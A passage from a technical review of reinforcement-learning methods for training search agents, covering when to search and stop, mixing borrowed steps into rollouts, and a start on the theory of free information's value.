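Lin and colleagues also score the decisions themselves. Their score combines precision, the share of skipped searches that the model could do without, and recall, the share of questions answerable from memory on which it skipped searching:

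decision score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

AdaSearch scored 54.0 with Qwen and 60.6 with Llama, compared with 47.3 and 53.4 for a fixed search penalty. Search-R1 scored close to zero, as would any agent that always searches. An agent that never searches is a better baseline. Lin and colleagues report 23.1 for the trained Qwen version, but their formula gives about 36.

AdaSearch's decisions were still often wrong. When the models skipped searching, Qwen answered correctly only 45.1% of the time and Llama 53.0%, though a search would also have failed on many of the questions they got wrong. AdaSearch also decides only once per question whether to search, so it does not teach an agent when to stop searching.

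### Search-G1: a reward from internal representations

SAAS has to run extra attempts without search on every training question. *Search-G1* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this work by training two small classifiers on the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers the model computes as it processes text. The first uses the representation at the end of the prompt to estimate b, the probability that the model can answer without searching. The second uses the representation at the final answer to estimate d, the probability that deleting the retrieved passages would change that answer.

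To get labels for the classifiers, the researchers set aside 300 questions. They have the model answer each one without searching, then delete the retrieved passages from its search trajectories and have it answer again. They repeat this about every 25 training updates. The reward is:

- 1 + 0.5b for a correct answer without searching
- 1 + 0.6d(1 − b) for a correct answer after searching, less 0.02 if the agent searched more than once
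- 0.05 for a wrong answer
- −0.1 for an invalid output

If b is 0.9 and d is 0.8, a correct answer from memory receives a reward of 1.45 and a correct answer after two searches receives 1.03. If b is instead 0.1, the rewards are 1.05 and 1.41. Every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one, which SAAS does not guarantee for partly correct answers. The factor d also rewards the agent for relying on what it found. The reference reward in NoisyInstruct has a similar aim.

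On Natural Questions, with Qwen2.5-7B, Search-G1 answered 51.2% of questions exactly right, averaging 1.86 searches per question. Search-R1 reached 41.7% with 3.09 searches, and an adapted version of SAAS reached 48.6% with 2.05. Search-G1's gains over Search-R1 were statistically significant, but its 1.7-point accuracy lead over the strongest competing method could be due to chance (95% interval: −0.6 to 4.0).

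These results do not establish that Search-G1 searches less than the original SAAS. With the same question set and starting model, Tang and colleagues report 0.74 searches per question for SAAS, while Cheng and colleagues measured 2.05 for their adaptation of it. Search counts depend heavily on the set-up, so comparisons are safest within a single study.

The small penalty for repeated searching seems to have improved accuracy as well as reduced the number of searches. When Cheng and colleagues removed it, the 7-billion-parameter model's searches on 2WikiMultiHopQA rose from 2.50 to 3.14 per question, and its accuracy fell from 47.5% to 44.9%.

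### Stopping too early

An agent can also answer before it has the evidence. An AutoRefine agent was asked for the father-in-law of Catherine I, Latin Empress, which requires finding her husband and then his father. It searched once and answered "Philip I of Courtenay", her own father. The right answer was Philip III of France.

*Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called SARL to correct this failure. After the agent answers a training question, the same model reads the whole trajectory in a fresh context. It lists the facts the question depends on, checks whether the agent looked for each one, and ends with "COMPLETE" or "INCOMPLETE". If the verdict is "INCOMPLETE", the agent receives the assessment as feedback, searches further and answers again. These assessments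 take place only during training, so the trained agent has to identify missing information without them as it searches.

If the model makes n assessments, the reward is

R = r_final × 0.8ⁿ⁻¹ + 0.5 × r_assess

Here r_final is the score for the last answer, and r_assess is 1 if the answer is right after the assessment, −0.1 if it was wrong before and after, and −2 if it went from right to wrong. Suppose one revision corrects the answer and a second assessment accepts it. The reward is then 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3. If the revision had instead made a right answer wrong, the reward would be −1. The factor of 0.8 discourages the agent from relying on repeated feedback.

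Before any training, Qwen2.5-7B labelled 73.2% of a set of failed Search-R1 trajectories as incomplete. This figure alone is weak evidence that its assessments are informative, because the instructions call for "INCOMPLETE" in any case of reasonable doubt, and a model that rejected everything would score 100%. Lee and colleagues provide stronger evidence with a control experiment that replaced the assessments with random verdicts and kept everything else the same. Accuracy on validation questions ended at 41.2%, compared with 55.5% for SARL, so the content of the assessments mattered and not just the chance to search again.

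On ten question sets, SARL averaged 42.9%, compared with 34.5% for ASearcher, the strongest baseline, and 34.2% for Search-R1. All three started from Qwen2.5-7B and trained on the same 45,000 questions. SARL searched about twice as often as ASearcher on most of the harder sets:

| Question set | Accuracy, ASearcher (%) | Accuracy, SARL (%) | Searches, ASearcher | Searches, SARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
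| HotpotQA | 52.0 | 61.4 | 3.58 | 7.94 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 39.0 | 64.5 | 3.32 | 8.62 |
| MuSiQue | 16.1 | 27.2 | 4.07 | 9.16 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 9.7 | 10.3 | 5.05 | 8.23 |

More searching does not guarantee this improvement. ReSeek, another agent that Lee and colleagues trained, searched 13.79 times per question on 2WikiMultiHopQA and answered only 28.8% correctly. SARL does not penalize searching, and its training took 2.3 times as long as Search-R1's. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, SAAS answered 53.6% of HotpotQA questions correctly with about one search each, and SARL answered 61.4% with about eight. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different training data and judges, but it suggests that the better method depends on how much a search costs.

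### The training collapse in AutoRefine

AutoRefine trains an agent to write a short refinement of what it has found after each search. This did not prevent early stopping when Lee and colleagues trained an agent this way with up to 32 turns per question. The agent's searches fell to an average of fewer than one per question, and to 0.01 on BrowseComp-Plus, where it answered nothing correctly.

They blame lazy likelihood displacement, in which GRPO lowers the probability of correct responses along with wrong ones. In their view, writing a reflection at every turn makes an agent especially vulnerable because the reflections accumulate over a long trajectory. As the probabilities fall, the agent abandons long searches and answers immediately. Lee and colleagues attribute SARL's stability to keeping its assessments outside the search loop.

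The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. Other agents also became unstable, even though they did not write reflections at every turn. Llama-3.1-8B trained with ordinary GRPO fell from 52.3% to 44.4% between steps 100 and 300, and SARL fell from a peak of 55.5% to 42.6% when the weight on r_assess was 0.2 instead of 0.5. Reflections in the search loop may make a collapse more likely, but they cannot be the only cause. AutoRefine's collapse also occurred with a much higher turn limit than in earlier work, so it does not show that the method fails on short searches.

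### Predicting whether retrieval will help

If a system could tell from the question alone whether retrieval would help, it could avoid needless searches without retraining the agent. Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026), in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, tested this for models that retrieve once and then answer. They had Falcon3-10B and Llama-3.1-8B answer questions with and without five retrieved passages, and measured the benefit as

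gain = log (answer quality with retrieval / answer quality without)

They then calculated the correlation between the actual gain and the gain each method predicted. A perfect predictor would have a correlation of 1, and a useless one 0.

| What the predictor uses | Correlation with the actual gain |
|---|---|
| Word statistics of the question and the collection | −0.08 to 0.14 |
| The question and retrieved passages, read by a trained text model | 0.12 to 0.50 |
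| The answering model's internal representations, with and without the passages | 0.35 to 0.61 |
| The passages and both finished answers | 0.45 to 0.89 |

The only predictors that can run before retrieval barely worked. They are simple measures, such as how rare the question's words are, and contain no information about what the model knows. The predictor based on internal representations did better, but it reads the retrieved passages, so it can run only after the search. It can still keep harmful passages out of the prompt and avoid the need to write two answers.

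Using retrieved passages only when the internal predictor expected a gain improved answers somewhat. With keyword-based retrieval, Falcon3's answers to Natural Questions received an average score of 0.477 from GPT-4o when the model always used the passages. Selective use raised the score to between 0.496 and 0.501. Choosing correctly for every question whether to use the passages would have scored 0.558. On HotpotQA, where retrieval helped more often, the score rose only from 0.525 to at most 0.530.

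Whether an agent should search depends on whether it already knows the answer and whether the search engine will return something useful. The agent can estimate from the question whether it knows the answer, and AdaSearch and Search-G1 show that training makes this estimate moderately accurate. It is much harder to predict whether search will help before the first results arrive, so agents that reconsider after each search have an advantage over those that decide once at the start.

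### When the model's knowledge or the search engine changes

A model's knowledge changes as it learns when to search. In one of Tang and colleagues' runs, the share of questions the model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. SAAS continually re-sorts the questions during training. When Tang and colleagues sorted them only once, before training, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy was 42.8%, three points lower than with SAAS.

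Search-G1's classifiers also become outdated as the model trains. Cheng and colleagues measured them by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. By training step 150, frozen classifiers that predicted whether the model needed to search had fallen to 0.48 for the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.50 for the 7-billion-parameter one, while retrained classifiers scored 0.79 and 0.80. Training with frozen classifiers raised the number of searches by about 14% but lowered final accuracy by only about one point, so much of Search-G1's gain in accuracy must come from other parts of its reward.

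The learned limits stay fixed after training ends. A model that learned to name the holder of a public office from memory will probably keep doing so after someone else takes over. The main SAAS and AdaSearch tests use a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and questions with fixed answers, so they cannot reveal this problem. A designer could rerun AdaSearch's second stage with an updated answer key, or require a search whenever a question is about something that changes.

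Whether a model should search also depends on the search engine. When Dado and colleagues replaced keyword matching with a retriever that compares embeddings, Falcon3 answered at least as well with retrieval as without it on 64% of Natural Questions, up from 51%. The better choice therefore changed for at least one question in eight, even though the model's knowledge stayed the same. AdaSearch's labels would not have changed, because they depend only on what the model can answer from memory.

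SARL's lead over ASearcher shrank to 0.6 points on BrowseComp-Plus, where the search engine and document collection were new to SARL. The smaller lead may reflect poor transfer, but the questions are also so hard for models of this size that neither agent answered many of them.

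## Reinforcement learning that mixes the agent's own steps with retrieved ones

The training methods described so far reward or penalize what the agent does in its own rollouts, so they can't reward a good approach that the agent never tries. Several teams have therefore added other text to the rollouts during training, such as a stronger model's solution, single steps from another agent, or notes the agent wrote after earlier attempts. Most of these teams test the agent without this text, so retrieval only has to improve the training data.

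### Why an agent's own rollouts may not be enough

If a model solves a hard problem 1% of the time, a GRPO group of eight rollouts will contain a correct answer only about 8% of the time. The other 92% of groups provide no training signal. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem with Llama-3.1-8B. On-policy training worked on an easy set of mathematics problems, but on a hard set the training reward collapsed to zero.

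On-policy training also tends to narrow what the model tries. When Yan and colleagues trained a Qwen model on-policy, the entropy of its output fell almost to zero after about 200 steps, so repeated attempts at a problem would have differed little.

*Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that got stuck repeating a failed action. Its task in ScienceWorld was to turn on a red light bulb, but there was no such bulb in the room. It should have searched the other rooms, but it kept trying to focus on the missing bulb as training continued. The agent could learn from its low score that it had failed, but not why.

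This limit is only a practical one, because a language model gives some probability to almost any text, so enough rollouts would eventually include a good one. Starting with easier problems, rewarding partial progress, and using borrowed text can all help the agent reach good behavior sooner.

### LUFFY: one borrowed solution in each group

For their method, LUFFY, Yan and colleagues collected about 45,000 mathematics problems with correct solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model than the one being trained. For each problem, the model in training produces seven rollouts, and DeepSeek-R1's solution is the eighth member of the group. Each member's advantage is its reward minus the group mean, without the usual division by the standard deviation.

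If all seven of the model's own attempts fail, the group mean is 0.125. The borrowed solution gets an advantage of 0.875 and each failed attempt gets −0.125. If six of the seven succeed, the mean is 0.875 and the borrowed solution gets 0.125, the same as each of the model's own correct attempts. The model therefore imitates the borrowed solution more strongly on problems where more of its own attempts fail.

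GRPO scales each update by the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability under the model that wrote it. For text from another model, LUFFY sets the second probability to 1, which avoids recomputing it with a model that uses a different tokenizer. The update for a token with probability π is then limited by π(1 − π), which is 0.25 for a token at 50% and 0.01 for one at 1%. The model therefore learns least from the tokens it gives the lowest probability, which may be the ones that teach it the new method. A version trained this way improved quickly at first, then stalled and ended up performing about as well as on-policy training.

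Yan and colleagues corrected this by replacing π with

f(π) = π / (π + 0.1)

which multiplies the update by 0.1 / (π + 0.1)². For a token at 1%, the update becomes about eight times as large. For a token at 90%, it shrinks to a tenth. These are the average scores with Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Training | Six mathematics sets | Three science and general sets |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 45.5 | 57.3 |
| Supervised, on the borrowed solutions | 44.1 | 47.5 |
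| Supervised, then on-policy | 48.2 | 44.8 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 |

LUFFY's main reported gains of 6.4 and 6.2 points are measured against the best models that other teams had published. Compared with on-policy training on the same problems, LUFFY gains 4.6 points in mathematics and 0.5 in other subjects. Supervised training on the borrowed solutions lowered scores in those other subjects by about ten points, a drop that LUFFY avoided.

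LUFFY adds a solution from another model alongside the rollouts of the model being trained, without inserting it into them, so the model being trained doesn't have to continue from the other model's idea. This may matter more for an agent, because its next search depends on everything in its context.

### RAPO's buffer of single steps

RAPO, which Zhang and colleagues presented at the KDD 2026 conference, inserts borrowed steps into the rollouts. The steps come from a Qwen3 agent with 14 billion parameters that had already gone through AEPO, a reinforcement learning method that Dong, Bao and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Agentic Entropy-Balanced Policy Optimization*. The procedure is as follows:

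1. Before training, the 14-billion-parameter agent makes 16 attempts at each training question. RAPO keeps the five with the highest rewards.
2. It stores each step of these trajectories under the history that preceded it.
3. During training, the smaller agent produces 16 rollouts per question. Eight are purely its own.
4. In the other eight, the agent writes the first step. At each later point where it would continue, there is a 50% chance that the program looks up the stored history most similar to the current one and inserts the step that followed it. The agent then writes the next step itself.
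5. The update leaves out the inserted tokens and adjusts the weight of the agent's own.

One of the training questions asks what lies to the north of a city where a certain moth lives. The agent might first search for the moth. The closest stored history would probably also be a search for the moth, and its next step might already name the city and look up its location. The agent would continue from there.

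A mixed rollout with two chances for an insertion has a 25% probability of getting none, in which case it is an ordinary on-policy rollout. Each group therefore has at most eight rollouts that contain an insertion, and often fewer.

For the mathematics and factual questions, the buffer holds 50,000 trajectories with 169,489 steps and about 15.6 million tokens, an average of 3.4 steps per trajectory and 92 tokens per step. A step formally includes its observation, but 92 tokens leave little room for three Wikipedia passages, so search results are probably shortened or missing in many stored steps.

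The training set has about 10,000 questions, so the buffer seems to hold five trajectories per question. If so, on questions where fewer than five of the 16 attempts succeeded, some stored steps must come from failed attempts. The most similar history will also often belong to the same question, making the inserted step close to a hint from a stronger agent that has already worked on it.

The prompt tells the agent that additional context may appear between two retrieval markers and that it should use this context if helpful. The agent can therefore tell inserted steps from its own text and is free to ignore them.

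### Masking and reweighting

RAPO masks the inserted tokens, as Search-R1 masks search results. LUFFY does the opposite and trains the model to reproduce the borrowed text.

Masking leaves mixed rollouts with fewer tokens to learn from. To compensate, RAPO changes the probability ratio r that GRPO uses for each of the agent's own tokens to

r̂ = (1 + m × F) × r

where F is the share of the rollout's tokens that came from the buffer and m is 0.05. If 40% of a rollout is inserted text, the factor is 1.02. It can never exceed 1.05, so the correction is very small compared with the share of tokens that masking removes. The changed ratio also goes through GRPO's limit on large updates, which a token with a positive advantage now reaches slightly sooner.

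### A reward for falling uncertainty

Some inserted steps will help and others will mislead. To separate them, Zhang and colleagues compare the average entropy of the agent's step before the insertion, H_before, with that of its step afterwards, H_after. The retrieval reward is

Z = tanh(2 × (H_before − H_after) / H_before) × H_before

The fraction is the relative fall in entropy. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1, and multiplying by H_before gives more weight to insertions that arrived when the agent was uncertain. Some examples:

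| Entropy before | Entropy after | Relative fall | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 25% | 0.37 |
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 25% | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | −25% | −0.37 |

A rollout's reward is the average over its insertions, or zero if it has none. Zhang and colleagues also give an information-theoretic argument for penalizing dependence on useless retrieved text.

Whether retrieval happens at each step is random, so the agent cannot learn from the reward to retrieve at better moments. The factor H_before, which they describe as a signal for well-timed retrieval, can only give more weight to rollouts in which the insertion happened to come at an uncertain moment.

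### Combining the retrieval reward with the outcome

RAPO standardizes the retrieval rewards within the group, as GRPO does with outcome rewards, to get a retrieval advantage. The final advantage of a rollout is

A = (1 + 0.2 × A_retrieval) × A_outcome

The retrieval reward thus strengthens or weakens the outcome signal and does not add to it. Consider a group of 16 in which four rollouts are correct, so that a correct answer has an outcome advantage of 1.73 and a wrong one −0.58. Eight rollouts have no insertion. In four, an insertion lowered the entropy from 0.8 to 0.6, and in the last four it raised the entropy from 0.8 to 1.0. The combined advantages are:

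| Effect of the inserted step | Retrieval advantage | If the answer is right | If the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy fell | 1.41 | 2.22 | −0.74 |
| No insertion | 0 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| Entropy rose | −1.41 | 1.24 | −0.41 |

A wrong rollout gets the largest penalty when the agent became more confident, and a smaller one when the inserted step left it less certain. This is sensible if the step misled the agent, because training then discourages the way it responded. But the name "reward" is misleading, because an insertion that lowers uncertainty in a wrong rollout increases the penalty.

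The factor can't reverse the sign of the outcome advantage, so a confident wrong answer never receives credit. With 16 rollouts, a standardized score can't fall below about −3.9, which keeps the factor above 0.2.

Standardizing also removes much of the effect of H_before. If all eight mixed rollouts earned 0.37, each would have a retrieval advantage of 1, and each of the other eight would have −1. The advantages would be the same if all eight mixed rollouts earned 0.09, so the size of the entropy drop matters only relative to other rollouts for the same question. In both cases, correct answers that the agent reached alone would count for less than correct answers after an insertion.

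### How much RAPO improves

Zhang and colleagues tested three models on ten sets of mathematics and factual questions, and one of them on four sets of web-search questions:

| Model and task | GRPO | Best rival reinforcement learning method | RAPO | Lead over the best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, ten sets | 40.7 | 43.7 | 47.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama3-8B, ten sets | 40.6 | 46.0 | 47.6 | 1.6 |
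| Qwen2.5-7B, ten sets | 46.7 | 49.6 | 51.3 | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web search | 15.1 | 15.9 | 17.0 | 1.1 |

The reported average gain of 5.0 points matches the mean of the four margins over GRPO (6.3, 7.0, 4.6 and 1.9). The mean lead over the best rival is 1.9 points. The web-search averages are also hard to interpret, because GRPO's printed scores on the four sets have an unweighted mean of about 22, not 15.1.

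The best competing method was Tree-GRPO for the smallest model, AEPO for Qwen2.5-7B on both kinds of task, and ARPO for Llama. Dong, Mao and colleagues (2025) introduced ARPO in *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization*. All three methods change how an agent samples its rollouts but use only text the agent wrote itself. RAPO had help from a trained 14-billion-parameter agent, so part of its lead may come from the better teacher.

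A fair comparison would give every method the same teacher. The table includes LUFFY, which averages 44.8 with the 7-billion-parameter model, below plain GRPO. But LUFFY's scores on the two AIME contests, 29.4 and 23.1, are identical to those Yan and colleagues reported for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is not the model Zhang and colleagues name. The mathematics scores for GRPO, ARPO and AEPO with the two larger models are also identical to those in the AEPO paper. Zhang and colleagues seem to have copied these results, and the AEPO experiments used a different search engine and larger training batches than theirs.

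RAPO's lead is larger on factual questions, which is also where the baselines do not match the earlier paper. With Qwen2.5-7B, it beat AEPO by an average of 2.9 points on the five factual sets and 0.6 on the five mathematics sets.

### Mixed rollouts compared with on-policy ones

To see what the insertions change, Zhang and colleagues embedded about 7,000 rollouts of each kind and clustered them. The mixed rollouts formed more clusters, earned higher outcome rewards and contained fewer tokens.

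The wider spread of embeddings is weak evidence for the method's central claim of greater diversity, because a mixed rollout contains passages by another model. Those passages could spread the embeddings out even if the agent's own steps stayed the same. A stronger test would compare only the steps the agent wrote after the insertion. The higher rewards are more informative, since they show that the insertions gave the training more successes to learn from. But one would expect a successful step on the same question to help.

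RAPO trained about 1.2 times as fast as the comparison method, because the agent doesn't generate the inserted steps and the update has fewer tokens to process. RAPO also avoided about 25% of tool calls, whereas ARPO avoids up to 50%. The timings cover each training step and apparently leave out the time spent building the buffer, for which the larger agent had to produce around 160,000 trajectories. A team that trains many agents on the same questions could build the buffer once and reuse it.

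### Random steps and reversed rewards

Each part of RAPO seems to contribute, since performance fell when Zhang and colleagues removed the retrieval reward, either of its two factors, or the reweighting. It fell furthest when they retrieved whole trajectories, which supports the choice of single steps. On HotpotQA, the method did best with eight mixed rollouts out of 16 and scored lower with more or fewer.

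Two other experiments make it harder to say why the method works. In one, Zhang and colleagues replaced a growing share of the retrieved steps with random steps from the buffer. RAPO still beat GRPO when all the inserted steps were random.

They conclude that the agent learns to judge what it retrieves. That is possible, and it would fit NoisyInstruct's finding that training on noisy contexts makes a model more robust. But the result means that at least part of the gain does not depend on finding a relevant step. Random steps still show the agent how a stronger agent phrases its searches and lays out its reasoning, and they make its rollouts more varied. Inserting random steps that the agent itself had written, or plain filler text, would help to separate these explanations.

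In the other experiment, Zhang and colleagues reversed the two parts of the retrieval reward. One reversal rewards a rise in entropy instead of a fall. The other gives more weight to insertions at confident moments instead of uncertain ones. These are the averages over five sets of factual questions with Qwen2.5-3B:

| Retrieval reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| Entropy falls, more weight when uncertain (RAPO) | 35.8 |
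| Entropy rises, more weight when confident (both parts reversed) | 33.6 |
| No retrieval reward | 31.1 |
| Entropy rises, more weight when uncertain | 29.9 |
| Entropy falls, more weight when confident | 29.3 |
| GRPO without insertions | 26.9 |

RAPO's version is best on all five sets, but the version with both parts reversed also beats having no retrieval reward on all five. This suggests that a fall in entropy is not simply a sign of good retrieval, because rewarding a rise should then do harm. Both successful versions favor a move toward a middle level of uncertainty, down from a high level or up from a low one. Perhaps a useful step makes an uncertain agent more confident and an overconfident agent less so. Nobody has tested this explanation, and without repeated training runs, some of the differences could be due to chance.

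The table also shows that mixed rollouts without any retrieval reward account for 4.2 of the 8.9 points gained over GRPO. The evidence for inserting retrieved steps is therefore stronger than the evidence for the entropy theory behind the reward.

RAPO beat GRPO with buffers from each of six teacher models, even an untrained Qwen2.5-3B, although stronger teachers gave better results.

### What the tests leave unmeasured

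Zhang and colleagues switch off retrieval from the buffer during evaluation, so the agent receives no stored steps, though it can still use its ordinary search tool. The scores therefore measure what the agent kept from training. The agent doesn't need the buffer after training, which is a practical advantage over ExpRAG and over reasoning traces retrieved at answer time.

It also means that the experiments do not show whether RAPO makes an agent selective. An agent could improve a great deal with RAPO and still follow misleading search results as readily as before. Testing for selectivity would require giving the trained agent both good and bad steps or documents and checking whether it used only the good ones. The random-step experiment comes closest, but its bad steps appeared only in training.

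### Whether lower entropy means better reasoning

ARPO is based on a measurement that complicates RAPO's reward. Dong, Mao and colleagues tracked the entropy of agents using a search engine or a Python interpreter. Entropy rose sharply in the first 10 to 50 tokens after each tool result, and search results raised it more than Python output did. It also rose during early reasoning, before any tool result, but stayed below the level it reached afterwards. The researchers attribute the rise after tool results to the difference between outside text and the model's own, and note that search results are varied prose while Python usually returns a definite number.

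By this account, uncertainty goes up after a tool result whether or not the result is useful. RAPO's reward could therefore be biased against some insertions. If the insertion comes right after the agent's first step, H_before measures the entropy of a step written before the agent had read any outside text, and H_after measures the entropy of a step written afterward. Entropy would tend to rise, which would lower the retrieved step's reward. This may be a common case, since the trajectories in the buffer average only 3.4 steps. The reward may also favor steps that used Python over steps that used search, because Python output is less surprising. The size of either bias is unknown, because averaging over a whole step dilutes a rise in the first tokens.

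ARPO treats the same rise as an opportunity. For each question, the agent produces some complete rollouts and keeps part of its budget in reserve. After each tool result, the program compares the entropy of the next few tokens with the entropy at the start. The chance of branching is

P = α + β × (normalized change in entropy)

and if P exceeds a threshold, the agent continues from that point along several separate paths. If one path ends in a correct answer and another in a wrong one, the steps they share receive roughly the average of their advantages, while the steps after the split receive different ones. This gives training a way to tell which continuation was better. With Qwen2.5-7B, ARPO averaged 58.3 over ten question sets in the AEPO tests, compared with 56.5 for GRPO.

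Following entropy too closely also causes problems. Dong, Bao and colleagues found that uncertain steps tend to come one after another, and that 93.4% of ARPO's branches were concentrated on one to three trajectories. AEPO therefore lowers the chance of branching after each consecutive uncertain step. It also multiplies the outcome advantage by an entropy term, a formula that Zhang and colleagues adopted for RAPO. But AEPO gives more weight to tokens that the model wrote with high entropy, so that the model learns most from correct choices it was unsure about, while RAPO gives more weight to rollouts in which entropy fell. LUFFY's developers regard falling entropy during training as a danger and present LUFFY's higher entropy as a sign of healthy exploration.

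These positions are partly compatible, since an agent may need to be uncertain while it looks for an approach and confident once it has found the evidence. Some evidence also supports treating high entropy as a sign of trouble, since distractors raised it in NoisyBench and faulty tools raised it in AgentNoiseBench. But entropy measures only confidence, and an accurate page that contradicts an agent's first guess should raise it too. RAPO partly addresses this by combining entropy with the outcome, which it can do only in training, when the right answer is available.

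A more direct measure would be a single step's utility ΔU, as defined at the start, estimated by continuing the rollout several times with and without that step. This would take many more rollouts, but even a small sample would show how well the entropy reward predicts how much a step actually helps.

### EMPO²: exploring with notes, then learning to work without them

RAPO and LUFFY need a stronger or at least different model to supply the borrowed text. Liu and colleagues' EMPO² uses tips that the agent writes itself. After each attempt, the agent writes a short tip about what happened, for example that it had partly connected a circuit but the battery was still missing. During later rollouts, it sometimes works without tips and sometimes receives up to ten that match its current situation.

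For rollouts with tips, EMPO² chooses at random between two kinds of update. One keeps the tips in the prompt, so the agent learns to use them. The other removes them and recalculates the probability of the same actions without them. Suppose a tip raises the agent's chance of looking for the bulb in another room from 5% to 60%. The second kind of update raises the 5% only if the attempt scores above average. The agent then learns to do without the tip what the tip had led it to do.

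Removing the tips makes the data off-policy, and some tokens become extremely unlikely. These tokens can produce updates large enough to break training, so EMPO² ignores any token whose probability falls below a threshold. LUFFY does nearly the opposite and strengthens the updates for unlikely tokens. The two methods address different failures, but a drawback of EMPO²'s threshold is that the tokens it drops may be the ones a tip changed most.

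Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and tested it without any memory. ScienceWorld scores run from −100 to 100:

| Training | ScienceWorld score | WebShop success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −61.3 | 7.8 |
| Reflexion (notes only, no training) | 17.1 | 28.8 |
| GRPO | 33.2 | 66.1 |
| EMPO² | 75.9 | 76.9 |

On the task of powering an electrical component, GRPO scored 15.1 and EMPO² scored 94.3. The reported 128.6% improvement in ScienceWorld is relative to a score that can be negative, so the 42.7-point gain is easier to interpret. In WebShop, the strongest competing method reached 75.2%, and its difference from EMPO² is within the variation between runs.

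The comparison with GRPO does not isolate the effect of the notes, because EMPO² also rewards the agent for reaching situations unlike those it has seen before. Training runs that left out one of the two kinds of update give more specific evidence. On the two ScienceWorld tasks tested this way, leaving out either kind made results worse.

EMPO² agents also used tips well on new tasks. Liu and colleagues took agents trained on one ScienceWorld task and, without further training, let them collect tips while working on a different one. Across three such task changes, scores improved by an average of 136% within ten rounds. GRPO agents improved in some cases and got worse in others. Three task changes is a small sample, and Liu and colleagues call the finding preliminary.

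### RetroAgent: choosing which lessons to retrieve

*RetroAgent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also trains the agent to learn from its own reflections. After each attempt, the agent writes a lesson and estimates how much of the task it completed. If that estimate exceeds the best average success rate so far on the same task, the agent receives the difference as an extra reward, even if the attempt failed. Only half the rollouts for each task receive retrieved lessons.

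In WebShop, giving lessons to half the rollouts led to a success rate of 75.3%, compared with 72.9% when all rollouts received them and 66.9% for plain GRPO. The team concludes that unaided rollouts keep the agent from settling too early on one strategy. RAPO's preference for eight mixed rollouts out of 16 is consistent with this. But the half-and-half result varied by 4.3 points between runs, so its 2.4-point advantage over giving lessons to all rollouts is weak evidence by itself.

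How the agent chooses its lessons made a larger difference. The next comparison starts from a stronger version of GRPO, which adds up rewards over the steps of a rollout in a different way:

| Lessons | WebShop success (%) | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7 | 2.7 |
| Most similar task | 70.1 | 5.5 |
| Similar task and past usefulness | 69.5 | 8.7 |
| Both, with a bonus for rarely used lessons | 78.6 | 1.6 |

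Retrieval by similarity lowered the average here, although it had helped the weaker version of GRPO. The full method gives each stored lesson the score

α × similarity + (1 − α) × (u + √(ln N / n))

where u is the lesson's usefulness, a running average of how well attempts went after the agent retrieved it, n is the number of times the agent has retrieved it, and N is the total number of retrievals. The square root is the bonus. After 1,000 retrievals, a lesson with a usefulness of 0.8 that the agent has used 50 times gets 0.8 + 0.37 = 1.17 for the second part. A lesson with a usefulness of only 0.5 that it has used five times gets 0.5 + 1.18 = 1.68 and wins if the two are equally similar.

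Usefulness cannot exceed 1, so for rarely used lessons the bonus outweighs it. The method therefore rotates through the relevant lessons more than it searches for the best one, and most lessons ended up with about five uses each. With similarity alone, the agent kept returning to a small group of lessons, many of them more than 15 times. Variety may therefore explain much of the gain, and it may also explain why RAPO still worked with random steps. Successful trajectories were also more varied with the full method than with plain GRPO (diversity scores of 2.13 and 1.85).

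RetroAgent keeps its lessons during testing. Removing them lowered success in WebShop from 78.9% to 76.8% for one version, and from 82.3% to 77.1% for a version that also trains the agent to judge its own attempts. Most of the benefit had become part of the model, even though RetroAgent has no update like EMPO²'s that removes the notes.

Without memory, the two methods do almost equally well in WebShop. EMPO² reaches 76.9% and the two versions of RetroAgent reach 76.8% and 77.1%, all from the same Qwen2.5-7B model and with similar GRPO baselines. The set-ups differ, so the match may be a coincidence, but it gives no evidence that training specifically without the notes is necessary when half the rollouts never had them. Memory's contribution also looks modest, since RetroAgent's stronger version of GRPO reached 74.7% with no lessons, only two or three points lower.

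## Mathematical accounts of useful and harmful retrieval

Theories of retrieval predict when extra text should help, based on assumptions about the model that reads it. The oldest result is that information that takes no resources to obtain never hurts an ideal reasoner on average. If so, the harm seen in experiments must come largely from how models use the retrieved text.

### Why free information cannot hurt an ideal reasoner

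The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that looking at free evidence before a decision never lowers the expected utility of an ideal Bayesian reasoner. Such a reasoner assigns a probability to each possible state of the world, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, and chooses the action with the highest average utility given them. The idea is older than Good's paper. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds a forerunner in a 1931 article by Hosiasson, and Ramsey's note *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, first printed in 1990, also contains a proof.

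Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and the reasoner gives A a probability of 60%. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so answering A immediately scores 0.60 on average. A search carries no penalty and would return a passage supporting one of the answers, the right one 80% of the time.

| Passage supports | Chance of this passage | Probability of A afterwards | Best answer | Chance it is right |
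|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.56 | 0.86 | A | 0.86 |
| B | 0.44 | 0.27 | B | 0.73 |

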